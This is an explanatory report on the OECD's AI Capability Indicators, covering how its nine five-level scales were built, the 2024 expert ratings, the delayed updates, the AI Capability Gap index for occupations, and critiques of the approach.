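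The project had already begun to examine what such direct measures could offer. According to the OECD, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo drew up criteria for choosing good measures and tried the criteria on 36 existing tests. Avrin, Elena Messina and Swen Ribeiro sorted formal evaluations from French and American government laboratories by the capabilities they cover, and looked for capabilities that nobody had evaluated. Yvette Graham combined language benchmarks into a single measure that allows a comparison with people.

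The team kept expert judgement for choosing and interpreting the direct measures, and for rating AI where no adequate test exists. Such gaps arise when a task has little commercial value or is so far beyond current systems that researchers have not written a test for it. In 2025 the OECD acknowledged that advanced levels of capability often still lacked adequate benchmarks.

This division of labour means the project now most needs expert judgement where benchmarks are scarce, which is also where it has least reason to trust that judgement. Experts rated AI most consistently in literacy, where they had plenty of benchmarks to guide them, and least consistently in numeracy, where few benchmarks were close to the test questions.

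## How did separate studies become a plan for regular measurement?

The pilot and later studies each assessed AI at a single date, but the project team had wanted a series from the start. Elliott asked for an ongoing programme in 2017. Schleicher used the phrase "PISA for AI" in his foreword to the OECD's 2021 volume and described AIFS as a baseline for monitoring AI in the longer term. Mila Staneva made the aim more precise in her overview of the 2023 volume. She wanted measures of AI comparable to economic growth, inflation or the unemployment rate, so that people without technical knowledge could see when something important had changed.

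Staneva set four criteria for such measures:

- Understandable: there should be only 5 to 10 measures, each with a few levels described in words.
- Comprehensive: together they should cover every aspect of AI likely to have large effects on society.
- Repeatable: the OECD should be able to repeat the assessment at regular intervals, with standardised instruments and an established process for consulting experts.
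- Policy relevant: they should compare AI with people, so that governments can draw conclusions about education and employment.

The third criterion, that the measures be repeatable, is the hardest to meet. A statistical office can collect prices and apply the same formula every month, but nobody has such a formula for AI. When the OECD published its indicators in 2025, it replaced "repeatable" with "responsive", meaning that it would track progress through systematic updates. It also dropped the reference to standardised instruments, which most of the indicators still lack.

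The project had a six-year timetable. The team reviewed skill taxonomies and tests in 2019–20 and tried out ways of measuring AI in 2021–22. In 2023–24 it planned to combine the results into a set of measures, link them to occupations, and study the implications for work and education. The experts finished their ratings in November 2024, so the central task was nearly on time. The OECD released the AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025 as a beta version open to feedback.

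The June publication referred readers to a technical report released "alongside" it. But according to the OECD's project web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the report came out on 14 November, so for five months readers had the ratings with only a summary of the evidence. The technical report included a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta version.

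### How the scales work

The indicators combine tests with expert judgement, as the team had decided after its earlier studies. In the closing chapter of the OECD's 2023 volume, Elliott writes that the balance between the two shifts over time. Once AI has mastered a task, researchers lose interest and stop testing AI on it, so expert judgement is needed for the easiest tasks as well as the hardest.

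Each of the nine scales has five levels, which are unrelated to the five levels of PIAAC. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a definition of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the full range of human abilities.

According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. Some reviewers assessed the whole framework, and others assessed a single scale in their own field. Several contributors had worked with the project for years, so they know its difficulties well but are not outside critics. The OECD names Forbus, Graesser and Hernández-Orallo among the developers, and Davis and Cheke among those who gave reviews or advice.

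The OECD's full descriptions show that the evidence differs greatly between scales. For vision, the evidence was a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at Level 2, three reached Level 4 and none reached Level 5. For creativity, which had no comprehensive benchmark, the evidence was examples of what AI had produced. For knowledge, learning and memory, it was the design of systems, which suggested what they could store and learn.

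The OECD placed AI at Level 2 or 3 on every scale:

| Scale | Level, November 2024 | Leading systems | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Sound analytical reasoning; they also invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o had no body; AIBO could solve only basic problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and checking programs | Reliable handling of problems in everyday language |
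| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program | Aims of its own and the ability to judge its work |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Accurate judgement of what they knew |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning from experience while in use |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
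| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Handling varied objects in cluttered places |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Long tasks and reliable work with people |

These levels describe the best systems in each field, and no single system reached all nine. AlphaZero was rated Level 3 for creativity because it found surprising strategies in games, while language models were typically at Level 2.

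The OECD also gives two versions of the rating rule. One chapter says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, and another says most aspects. The difference affects the language rating, because the experts put the best models on the threshold between Levels 2 and 3. The models had most of what Level 3 describes, so they received a 3, but they would have received a 2 under the stricter rule.

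### Problem solving from Level 1 to Level 5

Kenneth Forbus and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. They ranked problems mainly by how much of the work of understanding the situation falls to the machine:

- At Level 1, someone has already stated the problem in precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints. Examples are drawing up a schedule or diagnosing a straightforward illness from test results.
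- At Level 2, the system also reasons about space, time and change, and predicts how a situation might develop. The problem still comes in the usual technical concepts of its field.
- At Level 3, the problem comes in everyday language, like a word problem in a school test, and the system has to turn it into a structured form. It can also reason about people's intentions and about ethical questions that someone describes to it.
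- At Level 4, the system finds the problem for itself in a complex social setting, solves it with common sense and some professional knowledge, and learns from the experience.
- At Level 5, it solves messy problems that cut across fields such as law, medicine and education. It can resolve conflicts and notice subtle ones, such as bullying.

The experts based the overall rating of Level 2 on symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit logical rules. These programs were already far better than people at narrow tasks like planning deliveries. Language models could accept a problem in everyday language, which is a Level 3 ability, but they were so unreliable that Forbus and Kyllonen put them nearer Level 1 for the kinds of problems they could solve. The experts thought this was still true of the preview of o1, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before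 it answers.

A system at one level of the scale should also be able to do what the lower levels describe. Language models did not fit this order in 2024 because they had some Level 3 abilities without having mastered Level 2. Planning programs had the opposite profile, so a rating of 2 for "AI" leaves out a difference that matters to anyone choosing between the two.

### What the OECD planned and what it delivered

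The OECD intended the beta version to start a regular cycle. It opened a repository where researchers can submit tests for use in later ratings, and it announced four further activities, including a monthly survey and forecasts. The survey was to be modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, who give their views on current policy questions. For the forecasts, groups of experts would study research plans and identify which missing capabilities AI might soon acquire.

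| Activity | Planned date | Public evidence of delivery by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First update of the ratings | Early 2026 | None |
| Monthly survey of experts | Launch in 2026 | None |
| Forecasts of breakthroughs | First attempt in 2026 | None |
| New tests for capabilities without good benchmarks | Workshop in 2026, development from 2027 | None for the workshop; development not yet due |

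In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a blog post about the 2025 release, the team promised to "update the scales in early 2026". No updated ratings appeared on the OECD's project page in mid-2026, when it listed publications up to 26 May. There are also none among the recent entries in the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* publication list, which run to 17 November 2026. The team may have done some of this work without publishing it.

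The team's two priorities for the year were narrower than the original plan. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was drawing comments in February 2026, lists them as keeping the indicators up to date and linking the indicators to job tasks and skills. Only the link to jobs has produced visible results. The team presented a database of AI's implications for occupations on 1 April at a conference session, the OECD's *AI’s Implications for work* (2026), and a working paper followed in May.

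### From capability levels to jobs and schools

The May paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, introduces the AI Capability Gap index. The index compares the level an occupation requires on each of the nine scales with the level AI has reached, and combines the shortfalls into a total. A total near zero means AI comes close to everything the occupation requires.

The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, and billing clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero. Community and social service work has the largest gap, at 6.4.

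The index is more transparent than a single expert verdict on whether a machine could do a job, because readers can see which capability accounts for the gap. But the scales give it two weaknesses. First, AI's nine levels belong to different systems, and an employer can't assume that a language model, a vision system and a robot arm will work together as one worker, so the index could make some occupations look more exposed than they are. Second, the scales use different human standards. Level 5 in vision means ordinary human sight, while Level 5 in creativity means the work of world-class artists and inventors. The size of a one-level gap therefore varies between scales, which makes the total hard to interpret.

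In 2023 Elliott had planned a more detailed study, in which AI experts and job analysts would take 25 to 100 work tasks from across the economy, decide which parts AI could do, and redesign each task around what was left for a person. This would have shown how a job might change, which a gap score cannot show. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* now lists analysis of individual tasks among the possible extensions of the exposure measure.

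The counterpart for schools is a 49-page working paper on education, dated 21 November 2025 and subtitled *Emerging implications and a case study on writing*. Elliott's plan for this strand drew on the example of the calculator, which changed what students practised in mathematics but did not end mathematics teaching. He wanted researchers to work out how similar support from AI would affect other subjects.

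Writing is a good test of whether the scales can guide a curriculum, because they place different kinds of writing at different levels. On the knowledge scale, writing stories and summarising information are at Level 3, which AI had reached by 2024. On the creativity scale, writing a wedding speech that picks out the right moments from a couple's lives is at Level 4, which AI had not reached. Many people were using chatbots to draft speeches by then, so the rating depends on how personal and apt a speech has to be. A teacher would need to know that standard to decide what to practise in class.

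Elliott had also hoped to group capabilities by how people acquire them. Schools teach basic skills, such as reading, to nearly everyone and professional skills, such as medicine or plumbing, to smaller groups. People learn common skills, such as moving about and understanding speech, mostly without lessons. If AI advanced fastest in common skills, more people would need formal education, and if it advanced fastest in the skills schools teach, people might need less. He expected large numbers of people to be displaced from work only if AI advanced quickly in all three types of skill. The nine published scales do not use this grouping, although it would have answered an education ministry's questions more directly.

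### Can the ratings keep up with AI?

The published ratings are now two years old. They exclude OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two stronger reasoning models that were available before the indicators came out but that the team left for the next edition. The exposure measure of May 2026 had no newer published ratings to build on, and newer ratings could change its results considerably. According to Wealth Professional, a one-level rise in AI's cognitive capabilities would extend high exposure from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences.

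In 2025 the OECD gave formal reasoning as an example of something language models were poor at, but this judgement was soon outdated. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

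These proofs would not necessarily raise the OECD's overall rating for problem solving. Mathematicians state the Riemann hypothesis in the standard concepts of their field, so under the scale's wording it is a Level 2 problem, however difficult. Level 3 also requires reasoning about people's intentions, which a proof does not test. The proofs do overturn the view that language models belong near Level 1. They are weaker evidence of reliability elsewhere, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof and reject errors, while most workplaces have no such check.

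Ranking problems this way makes sense for studying jobs, since many workers have to notice what needs doing and few have to prove theorems. It is less suitable for warning governments about progress in AI, because a minister who saw problem solving rated at Level 2 in both 2024 and 2026 would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

The OECD argues that its framework can cope with the speed of AI because it is based on human abilities, which change little. The framework should stay stable and informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance, whereas researchers have to replace a benchmark once AI has mastered it. This is a good reason to keep the scales, but the OECD still has to update the ratings. The levels are also less fixed than its argument implies. The lowest levels describe what AI had already achieved and the highest describe what was still difficult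 for it, which the OECD says is why every rating came out at 2 or 3. The order of the levels therefore partly reflects what was hard for AI in 2024. If AI masters the remaining capabilities in a different order, the OECD will have to rewrite the levels as well as the ratings.

The OECD's scales are inconsistent in how they treat hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. The knowledge scale places a solution at Level 5, while the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at Level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales and that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

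Independent criticism of the published indicators is scarce, and most outside comment dates from the project's 2021 report. In *PISA for machine learners*, Stephen Downes (2021) remarked in passing that he expected the OECD to underestimate what AI can do. He was responding to Ben Williamson, who objected that the project's focus on skills could displace other ideas of what education is for. That objection would hold even if every rating were accurate and up to date. In a post republished by the NEPC, an American education policy centre, Williamson added that the project could encourage governments to reform schools in anticipation of technology.

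Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) raise a more technical challenge in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They argue that human judgements of AI quickly become outdated, and that experts are more reliable when they describe what their own work requires. Among the co-authors, Hernández-Orallo helped develop the OECD's metacognition scale, and Tešić and Cheke reviewed or advised on the indicators.

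Their method uses a language model, following rules written by human experts, to label existing benchmark questions by how much they demand of 18 capabilities, such as working memory. A system's results on the labelled questions give its capability profile. The researchers profiled six AI systems this way and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. When a new model appears, they can test it on the same questions without convening a panel, which comes closer to what Staneva meant by "repeatable".

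The method has gaps too. Employees rated how important each capability was rather than how much of it the job needed. The results can therefore rank tasks by how well AI suits them, but can't show whether AI is good enough to do any of them. The method also leaves out physical abilities. The OECD has a scale for these, and testing a model with written questions would be of little use in measuring them.
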